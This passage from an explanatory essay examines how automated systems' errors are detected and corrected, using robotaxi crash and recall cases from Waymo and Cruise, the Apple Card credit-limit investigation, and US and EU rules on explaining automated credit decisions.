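A crash rate also leaves out bad driving that doesn't end in a crash. Streetsblog USA mentions Waymo cars that blocked emergency vehicles or drove past school buses, and the school bus incidents led to a recall. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, angry or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues write that beating that average does not make a car "safe".

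### What outsiders can and cannot inspect

Researchers have official estimates of how many miles people drive, but their data is missing about half of human drivers' crashes. They have nearly all the robotaxi crashes, but Waymo is the only company that publishes enough about its driverless mileage to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes that passed the researchers' filter. Nobody can tell whether that is a lot for the distance its cars drove, because Cruise did not release mileage by place and period.

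IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage. The agency declined in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It described its crash-reporting order as an early-warning system for defects that is "not currently" meant for comparing one technology with another, and said it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. This is partly reasonable, because one alarming report can be enough to start the search for a fault. But the federal rules are therefore designed to find errors for repair, and do little to establish whether the machines are safer than people.

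The reporting rules have also become lighter since the period IIHS studied. Since June 2025, companies must report a driverless crash within five days if anyone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle needs a tow, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. They report lesser crashes monthly, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit another vehicle. This removes many of the trivial reports that Teoh and colleagues had to exclude by hand.

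According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for. An outsider would need this information to trace a fault to a particular software update. Nearly all the descriptions that the IIHS team read were at least partly blacked out, and some were blacked out entirely.

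### The Cruise collision

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan hit a woman at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Philip Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes the technical failures. The software did not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit. It lost track of her after the Nissan struck her, and it failed to detect her under the taxi even though a camera could partly see her legs. Pulling over after a crash normally gets a car safely out of traffic, but the software misjudged the collision and pulled over when it should have stayed still. Koopman,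 an engineer, adds that Cruise could have prevented the dragging without improving the car's perception, by making it wait for a remote operator to confirm that it could move.

On 7 November, 36 days after the crash, Cruise filed a recall, a formal notice to the regulator of a safety defect and its remedy. It covered 950 vehicles, and the remedy was new software. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency's closing summary of its investigation, Cruise said that with this update the taxi "would have remained stationary".

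This case largely fits the argument from repair. Engineers had the car's recordings and identified a specific fault, which one update could correct in every vehicle. Hit-and-run drivers cannot be corrected this way. But the recall dealt only with what the car did after a collision, not with its earlier failures to anticipate the impact and keep track of the woman.

### Who learned about the dragging

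Cruise had the evidence within hours. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood on the street, and at 3:45 the next morning an engineer told colleagues in a chat that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed officials that day. These details come from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The information Cruise gave to different audiences varied widely.

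| Audience | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended before the taxi hit the woman, and no mention of the dragging |
| NHTSA | A video call in which the dragging did not play, then a copy of the full video the same day. The written reports left out the dragging until 3 November |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | A video call with no spoken mention of the dragging. The two sides dispute which video Cruise played |
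| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and a discussion of the dragging |

Cruise planned to play the full video at the briefings, let it "speak for itself", and wait for questions. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories, which had left out the Nissan and blamed Cruise for the whole accident. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them.

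That finding warrants some caution because Cruise and General Motors commissioned the investigation, which did not interview the regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

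Cruise's fines were small. It paid $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 and $500,000 in the criminal case, which prosecutors agreed to suspend for three years if Cruise complied with their terms. California's utilities commission fined it another $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The consent order also required Cruise to report its mileage by zip code, and NHTSA later declined to require this kind of information from the whole industry.

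Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company then stopped driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). By January 2025 Cruise had ceased operations, and NHTSA closed its investigation. The only evidence in the agency's closing summary that the update would have worked is Cruise's own statement.

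This case partly fits O'Neil's argument that a driverless car's failures get fixed because they make headlines. The company wrote a repair quickly, and the punishment was severe. But the headlines also gave its executives a reason to talk about the Nissan and keep quiet about the dragging, and the public learned what had happened only after regulators had pieced it together. The accident happened in the middle of a city with cameras running, so it had far more witnesses than a wrongly refused loan does, but even that did not guarantee honest disclosure.

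### Safer, or easier to repair

The Waymo results support handing driving to machines, at least on the streets where the company has tested them, but this support does not depend on the argument from repair. The machine in the invented office needed an early repair because it began with a higher error rate than the staff. Waymo's cars already have a lower crash rate than human drivers, so they do better even if nobody ever repairs them.

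Advocates of driverless cars often rely on this simpler case. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that the cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year. If so, that would be an excellent reason to adopt them even if engineers could not explain any of the remaining crashes.

The crash rates also don't show that repairs are making the cars safer. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 and 47 crashes in those years, so the drop could easily be chance. Earlier studies, which used different methods, put the cars' advantage over human drivers at 64% in 2017 and 55% in 2024. Teoh and colleagues interpret the record as Waymo maintaining its level of safety while it expands into new areas, and the data don't seem to support a stronger conclusion.

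Cruise's engineers traced a serious fault and wrote a correction for the whole fleet in about five weeks. Few institutions can find and correct a fault across their human staff that quickly. But nobody outside the company could work out whether its cars were safer than human drivers, either before or after the correction.

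## The Waymo recall over stopped school buses

Cruise closed before anyone could see how well its repair worked on the road. Waymo repaired a different fault more than a year ago, and federal investigators are examining whether that repair was good enough.

Waymo issued the recall because its cars drove past stopped school buses. Every American state forbids this while the bus's stop arm (a hinged sign on the driver's side) is out, because children may be crossing. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA figures in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

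### How the fault came to light

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites a media report as the prompt. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it very likely that they had done this before. The crash-reporting rules had not brought the incident to the agency's attention because there was no crash.

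Austin's school district already had evidence of Waymo's violations on file. It has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor called BusPatrol filters the footage, and the district's police confirm each violation and mail a ticket to the vehicle's registered owner. But none of the district's bus drivers had mentioned Waymo cars, and the district went back through its footage to look for them only after the Atlanta case prompted it to, as Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports.

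Austin ISD found 19 violations between the start of the school year on 19 August and 14 November. Its lawyer put the rate at 1.5 a week in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one case, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

This case supports O'Neil's point about publicity. The cameras recorded all of these violations, but nobody looked for a pattern until a news story prompted them to.

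### The cause that Waymo found

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which covers its software recall of 3,067 vehicles. The company said it had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way.

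By Waymo's account, the courtesy feature had caused no such trouble with the old predictions, and the trouble came from combining it with the new ones. Neither the feature nor the new predictions looks like a mistake on its own, so someone reviewing them separately could easily have missed the problem.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while studying a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it in every car between 5 and 17 November. It finished eight weeks after 22 September, when, by its account, the fault caused its first incident. The company announced the recall in December, when every car already had the correction.

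So far this is a good example of the argument from repair. Waymo noticed a change in an error rate, traced it to one software release and corrected about 3,000 vehicles within two weeks. But the cause Waymo found probably did not account for all the violations. If the engineers were studying an increase, some incidents must have come before it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported six cases in Atlanta since May, months before the August release. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, whereas Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 14 November. Some of the other seven may have been citations that Waymo had not yet received or classified. Any others had a different cause, and correcting this fault would not necessarily prevent more of them.

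The filing lists "other enhancements" to the cars' behaviour around school buses as part of the remedy, but gives no details of them.

### The violations that followed

Waymo told the school district on 5 November that it had updates in place to solve the problem. The district complained in a letter that five of the 19 violations happened after that date. But Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, and the latest of the 19 videos is from the 14th. The cars in the five later videos may not have had the update yet, which weakens those violations as evidence against it.

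The later cases are harder to explain away. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students and had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The district then lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. More violations followed in December, and another on 12 January brought the district's total to 24.

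That makes five violations in the eight weeks after the update, or about five school weeks excluding the usual holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, one would expect seven or eight in five school weeks. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the Austin count alone is not enough to tell whether the update helped. Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement". That could be true, especially if it had more cars on the road by then, but it published no figures to check the claim against.

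### The remote agent's answer

The violation on 12 January is the best documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has examined it. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), draws on video evidence.

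At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty, oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then overtook the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, a service whose staff give driverless cars information or advice: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the stop arms, and so did the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

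The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, but the facts it has published suggest a different fault from the one in the recall. This car stayed where it was until a person gave it wrong information, whereas in the recall a car moved because its software calculated that it was in the way. The November update could have worked as Waymo intended and still made no difference in this incident.

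It would be easy to put the whole failure down to the agent. The agent did get it wrong, but three other things had to go wrong as well:

- The car could not settle for itself whether the signals were on. More training on bus lights might fix this, and Waymo has collected data on light patterns with the school district.
- One answer from one person was enough to set the car moving. Waymo could require a second opinion whenever the car's own sensors suggest that a stop arm is out.
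- The car did not stop again as it approached arms that were still extended. Software could make it check once more before it passes.

Each change has a drawback. A car that cannot act on a "No" from a remote agent may sit for a long time behind a bus that has broken down, and Waymo presumably has remote agents partly to avoid such blockages. None of the changes would make the agents more accurate. For that, Waymo would have to look at their training, their workload and what they see on their screens. The NTSB's preliminary report does not describe what this agent saw. If it was a still picture, for instance, flashing lights might have been dark at that instant, and improving the video would help more than improving the agents' accuracy.

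Waymo's car did wait for a remote operator, as Koopman thought Cruise's should have, but the operator's answer changed a correct decision to a wrong one. Having a person confirm a decision helps only if the person answers that question more accurately than the machine. A company can measure this by showing its remote operators recorded scenes and counting their mistakes. An audit of the driving software alone would not reveal the problem.

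On 3 December, nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses, explain the software's decisions in each incident, and hand over video of any remote session involved. No investigator could get records like these from the drivers of the other five cars that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Those drivers may not have noticed the bus, or may have copied the cars in front.

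### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its earlier investigation with recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) says that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update.

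A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed. The "majority" of incidents could have come after the update even if it made them less frequent. About 13 school weeks passed between the start of Austin's 2025 school year and the end of the update, and roughly 35 between then and the query. If NHTSA counted incidents equally thoroughly in both periods, most would fall after the update even if the weekly rate had dropped by 60%. The period the agency used may be shorter, and the number of Waymo cars on the road also changed. The statement does show that the violations continued after the update.

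The public cannot calculate the rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency marked both Waymo's count of incidents and the total as confidential in the filing. The figure left public was eight citations from the Austin district.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny could not check this. If it is true, and if the cameras and police in Austin worked as before, it is better evidence of repair than anything in the recall filing. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query. At the autumn 2025 rate, Waymo's cars would have received around 30 citations in that time in Austin alone, and getting none by luck is practically impossible.

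Even then, the November update would deserve little of the credit, because whatever stopped the tickets probably came later. Waymo did not say in its statement what that was, but it might have been new driving software, better remote assistance or different routes. A citation also requires a camera on the bus and somebody to review the footage, so a fleet could pass stopped buses without being cited in a city whose buses have no cameras. On the most favourable reading, Waymo took about six months to repair the problem, not the eight weeks its filing implies.

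### Whether fined drivers learn

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, implied that people correct their behavior after a fine and that Waymo's cars had not improved. He acknowledged to Fox 7 Austin that Waymo's 24 violations looked like few beside the more than 7,000 the district had issued. But he said that about 98% of the people who got a ticket in the first semester did not get a second.

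The 98% figure cannot support this. Take a driver who wrongly passes one stopped bus in every 1,000 he meets, and who meets 20 a year. His chance of getting through a year without a violation is

0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

Pickford's figure covers only one semester, and many drivers got their first ticket partway through it. A driver who erred once in every 250 encounters and met only five more stopped buses before the semester ended would have a 98% chance of avoiding a second ticket, even if he had learned nothing from the first.

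Ticketed drivers are not a random sample, which helps Pickford's case. Careless drivers are more likely to get a first ticket, and probably a second. Suppose that nine drivers in ten err once in 1,000 encounters, the tenth errs once in 50, and all of them meet 20 stopped buses a year. The careless tenth would make up about 65% of the drivers with a ticket. If nobody learned anything from being ticketed, only about 78% of ticketed drivers would get through the next year without another violation. If 98% did, the fines would be working very well.

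So the statistic is consistent with a large effect or none, depending on how much drivers differ and how many buses they meet. Tickets also go to the owner of the car, who may not have been driving. The district could estimate the effect better by comparing drivers whose tickets arrived quickly with drivers whose tickets happened to arrive late, much as the Italian researchers did with the teachers' test results.

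The district's yearly totals don't clearly show whether violations have fallen. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that there were 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before the work with BusPatrol began in 2024, and that there are now a little over 7,000. He also said repeat offending had fallen. But in the same month Pickford gave a figure close to 7,000, apparently for the school year so far. If both men meant August to January, the full-year total could be as high as before, or higher.

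Correcting drivers one at a time can do little about a problem that consists mostly of first offences. If 98% of ticketed drivers got only one ticket, stopping every driver from reoffending would have reduced the number of tickets the district issued that semester by only about 2%. Fines may also deter drivers who only hear about them, but the 98% figure doesn't measure that effect.

### The fleet as a single driver

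Comparing Waymo with one of these drivers is misleading because a fleet meets many more buses. In January, Education Week (2026) quoted Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Suppose the fleet has 2,000 encounters a week, all with stopped buses, and its cars err as often as the driver who errs once in 1,000 encounters. The fleet would average two violations a week. It would have about a 13% chance of a week without a violation and almost no chance of a month without one, while the driver, with the same error rate, would usually go for decades without a ticket.

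A fair comparison would therefore use violations per encounter. Waymo received 24 of the roughly 7,000 tickets in Austin, or about one in 290. Its cars did better than the average driver if they made up more than that share of the vehicles that met stopped buses there, and worse if they made up less. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had met. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing does not give those rates. Without these numbers, neither Pickford's contrast nor Waymo's stated aim of outdoing human drivers around school buses can be tested.

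The right correction still changes Waymo's whole fleet, while a ticket changes one human driver at most. The police could reasonably reply that Waymo has less reason to hurry than a human driver, because a $300 fine, or $7,200 for all 24 tickets, matters very little to the company.

### Limiting the cars before repairing them

On 20 November 2025 the school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo by email whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's demand. It believed that its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*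 (2025).

In two recalls the following spring, Waymo did restrict its cars first and look for a permanent fix afterwards.

| Fault | Restrictions on driving | Software fix |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | None at school hours, despite the district's demand | 5–17 November 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | From 20 April 2026, the day of the incident | Still in development when Waymo filed the recall in May |
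| Entering freeway construction zones | After incidents in April 2026, and again from 19 May | 16–29 June 2026 |

The flood recall began after an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. Claims Journal (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car, apparently the same one, was swept into a creek in San Antonio in late April. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), says the company changed its maps and weather rules on the day of the incident to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

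A month later, on 20 May, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding had come before any flash-flood advisory, which suggests that its restrictions depended partly on official warnings. Waymo then suspended all service in Atlanta, and soon in six cities, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. Such a restriction can start within hours because nobody has to understand the fault first, but it protects people only if the company can predict when the danger will arise.

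Waymo's first fix in the construction-zone recall also did not solve the problem. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put better information about closures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Seven cars making the same mistake in one day is an example of correlated error. This time Waymo kept the restrictions until it had found the causes. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June, after it had started installing new software.

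In the invented office, a restriction stops the machine's errors from adding up during *t*. The manager sends the cases the machine gets wrong back to the staff, or leaves them undecided, until the repair is ready. This makes a slow repair much less harmful and also protects against a repair that does not work.

School buses would have suited this approach better than floods do, because they run to a timetable. The district's demand covered more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. Many of the people who could not get a Waymo car would have travelled with a human driver instead, and human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Without rates per encounter, nobody outside the company can say whether Austin's children would have been safer. But instead of clearing the streets, Waymo could have asked the district for its bus routes and kept its cars off those streets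 at pick-up times, as it later changed its maps to keep them away from roads that flood.

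## The Apple Card complaints and the right to a reason

A wrong credit limit is much harder to recognise than a car driving past a school bus's stop arm.

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card, the Apple Card, in August 2019. Goldman decided who got one and how much they could borrow. In November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state whose law generally treats a couple's earnings as shared. Her limit was $57.24, according to Wieczner and Morris (2019) in *Fortune*. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied, in a tweet that PaymentsJournal reproduces, that his own limit was ten times his wife's, and added, "Hard to get to a human for a correction though".

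Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) wrote in *About the Apple Card* that she had never made a late payment, had no debts, and had a higher credit score than her husband. The card's representatives told her, "It's just the algorithm," and gave her no explanation and "no way to make my case." Then a manager who knew about the tweets told her that her limit would rise to match her husband's, again without any real explanation. She felt guilty because she thought a less privileged woman would not have got the same treatment.

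### What the regulator found

The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in the state, opened an investigation and published its findings 16 months later in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They looked for disparate treatment, which here would mean the bank deliberately used sex in its decisions. They also looked for disparate impact, which would mean a rule that never mentions sex still produced unequal results.

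For the second test they used regression analysis, which estimates how much an outcome differs between women and men whose other recorded characteristics are the same. In general form, such an equation looks like this:

limit = *a* + *b* × (applicant is a woman) + *c* × (credit score) + *d* × (income) + … + error

If *b* is close to zero, women and men with similar finances get similar limits on average. The Department reported that they did, and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind. It didn't publish its equation or its estimates, so outsiders cannot check which characteristics it held constant. Holding credit scores constant also excludes any unfairness in the scores themselves from the comparison. The Department acknowledged that unfairness as a separate problem.

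The bank could also explain each decision that people had complained to the Department about, citing factors such as debts, income and missed payments. Couples who shared all their money often had quite different credit records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

Inspection succeeded here, because a test on hundreds of thousands of applicants did not support a suspicion that had spread from a few striking cases. The blog post *Apple Card's Outsourced Algorithm* (2019) had warned at the time that Heinemeier Hansson was extrapolating from two related data points. But regulators can run the same kind of regression on loans that people approve. The Department mentions that in the previous year its examiners had caught other lenders giving their staff too much discretion.

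### What the average leaves out

A *b* of zero means that errors do not fall more heavily on women, but there may still be many errors. Suppose that half of the 400,000 applicants were women, and that the bank set far too low a limit for 1% of each sex. Then 2,000 women and 2,000 men would have the wrong limit, and *b* would still be zero. The regulator would be right to clear the bank, but none of those 4,000 people would learn anything useful from the decision.

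Some errors are in the data before the model runs. The Department cites a 2013 federal study that found that 5% of consumers had mistakes in their credit reports serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. If the Apple Card applicants were typical, about 20,000 of them had such a mistake. A regression that takes credit reports as given would count a woman as correctly treated even if her report included a stranger's unpaid debt.

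It is also unclear why the bank raised the limits of the two women whose cases started the investigation. It reviewed both couples' files again and matched the wives' limits to their husbands' within days, but the Department's report does not describe any mistake in the original decisions. If the bank found none, it raised the women's limits because of the publicity, and others with similar records presumably kept their low ones.

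The Department did criticise how the bank treated its customers. The bank gave its reasons to the Department but not to the people who had complained. It had also made new cardholders wait six months before they could challenge their terms. It dropped this rule within days of the tweets, which showed that it could have reviewed limits sooner. The Department blamed the rush to launch by a fixed date, which left the bank unprepared for customers who were surprised by their limits.

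### How a lender turns a score into reasons

American law requires lenders to give reasons, but mainly for refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that takes "adverse action" against an applicant must tell her the specific principal reasons. Approving her with a tiny limit does not normally count as adverse action. Refusing her request for a higher limit can count, but only if she follows the lender's procedure for asking. Goldman's six-month rule may therefore have spared it from explaining its decisions as well as from reconsidering them.

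The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, describes two ways of choosing reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. For example, a hypothetical applicant might score 145 when the pass mark is 190.

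| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying on time | 60 | 70 | 10 | 78 | 18 |
| Share of available credit in use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 48 | 28 |
| Age of accounts | 15 | 35 | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Income | 50 | 45 | −5 | 54 | 4 |

Under the first comparison, her main problem is that she uses too much of her available credit, and under the second, it is that her accounts are too new. Both answers are lawful and true, but she can't learn from either what would have been enough. If she paid her balances down to the level of the people who barely passed, she would gain 25 points and still be 20 points short.

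Machine-learning models are harder to explain because the effect of one entry can depend on the others. Suppose an applicant loses 30 points for having both a low income and high debts, and would lose none for either alone. A lender could replace her entries one at a time with those of a typical successful applicant and see how the score changes, but whichever entry it replaced first would get all the blame. A common solution, the Shapley value, averages over every possible order. It assigns 15 points to her income and 15 to her debts, so that the contributions add up to the whole gap:

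30 = 15 + 15

That is poor advice, though it looks fair, because she would get all 30 points back by fixing either problem, and the notice suggests that she has to fix both. The calculation also explains only the score the model gave, not whether the score was right. If the high debts on her record belong to someone else, she will get an accurate explanation of a wrong decision. The blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes German research showing that the most popular explanation methods have this limit.

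From June 2020, Goldman invited some refused applicants to join a programme of steps, such as reducing their card debt, that would lead to approval if they completed them. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a complicated algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons in these notices. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) dealt with lenders that tick a reason on the Bureau's sample form that isn't the real one. The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

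As of December 2026, American lenders must still give refused applicants specific reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require it. The Bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, mainly to remove disparate impact, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns notices. However, the Bureau no longer officially states that the duty applies to complicated models too.

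### The European rulings

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where the article allows such decisions, the person affected can usually demand that a human step in.

Credit bureaus had a way around this. After a lender refused a German woman credit, she asked the credit bureau SCHUFA about her score, and it described its method only in broad terms. It argued that it merely calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first interpretation of Article 22. The court held that a score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in the National Law Review. Otherwise an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender may not know how the bureau calculated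 the score and the bureau can say that it decided nothing.

The second case shows how much effort it can take to get an explanation. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing as too low. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She went to the data protection authority and then through the Austrian courts, one of which asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

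The Court held, as summarised in CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The invented applicant above did not learn this from her notice. A firm that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

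European borrowers gained a further right on 20 November 2026, when the European Union's consumer credit directive, *Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), began to apply. A borrower assessed by automated processing can ask for a clear explanation, give her own point of view, and have a person review the decision. This applies even if a computer only contributed to the assessment, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result. Whether borrowers can use the right yet depends on national law. La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026) reports that people in France can now ask for a human review, but Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reports that in October the European Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its rules.

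The Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that this would abandon the current ban on automated decisions with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states left the proposal out. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article remains in force until they finish.

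### Reasons, corrections and second looks

People who talk about a right to an explanation often also want errors corrected or decisions reviewed. An applicant may need to know why the lender refused her, get a false entry removed from her record, or have someone with authority reconsider her case.

| What the applicant gets | What it can put right | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
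| A reason | Nothing directly, but it shows her what to dispute or change | Lenders must give one when they refuse credit | Firms must explain automated decisions in terms she can understand |
| A correction of wrong data | False entries, such as a stranger's debt | She can dispute entries with the credit bureau | She can demand that whoever holds the data correct it |
| A reconsideration by a person | Accurate data that the model weighed badly, or facts missing from it | Federal law leaves this to the lender | She can request one under the new credit directive |

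Jamie Heinemeier Hansson believed her record was accurate, so a correction would not have helped her. A reason might have satisfied her curiosity but would not have raised her credit limit. She mostly wanted somebody to consider that she was wealthy and paid off her card every month.

A correction also doesn't guarantee a different decision. A credit bureau can delete the stranger's debt without telling the lender to reopen the application, and by then the applicant may have lost the car or flat she wanted the loan for.

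### Whether people want a human decider

Critics of algorithms often assume that people would rather have a human decide. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch tested this with 3,971 usable responses from Americans recruited online for 50 cents each. Each person imagined facing one of four decisions: a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial, a traffic fine or a coffee-shop gift card. Bambauer and Risch randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm to make the decision, gave them information about both, and let them switch.

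*When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the researchers' own summary published by Brookings, reports that 52.2% of people chose the algorithm overall and 58.4% chose it for the bank loan. People cared a great deal about accuracy and price. When one option had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% chose the more accurate option. When the algorithm offered a better price, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when the price was the same.

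The overall figure is less impressive than it looks, because the survey's offers favoured the algorithm. It was cheaper in about half of them and faster in about half, while the human was never cheaper or faster. When people knew nothing about error rates and everything else was equal, 65% chose the human. Even when they knew both had low error rates, 60% did.

Respondents also made their choice before anyone had refused them anything, and the survey did not vary whether they would get an explanation or could appeal. It is therefore weak evidence of what Jamie Heinemeier Hansson would have wanted after she received her $57.24 limit.

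In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants earn money from forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants who had first watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were much less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In most of the original experiments, the human alternative was the participant's own judgment, so part of the effect may be self-confidence rather than sympathy for human decision-makers in general.

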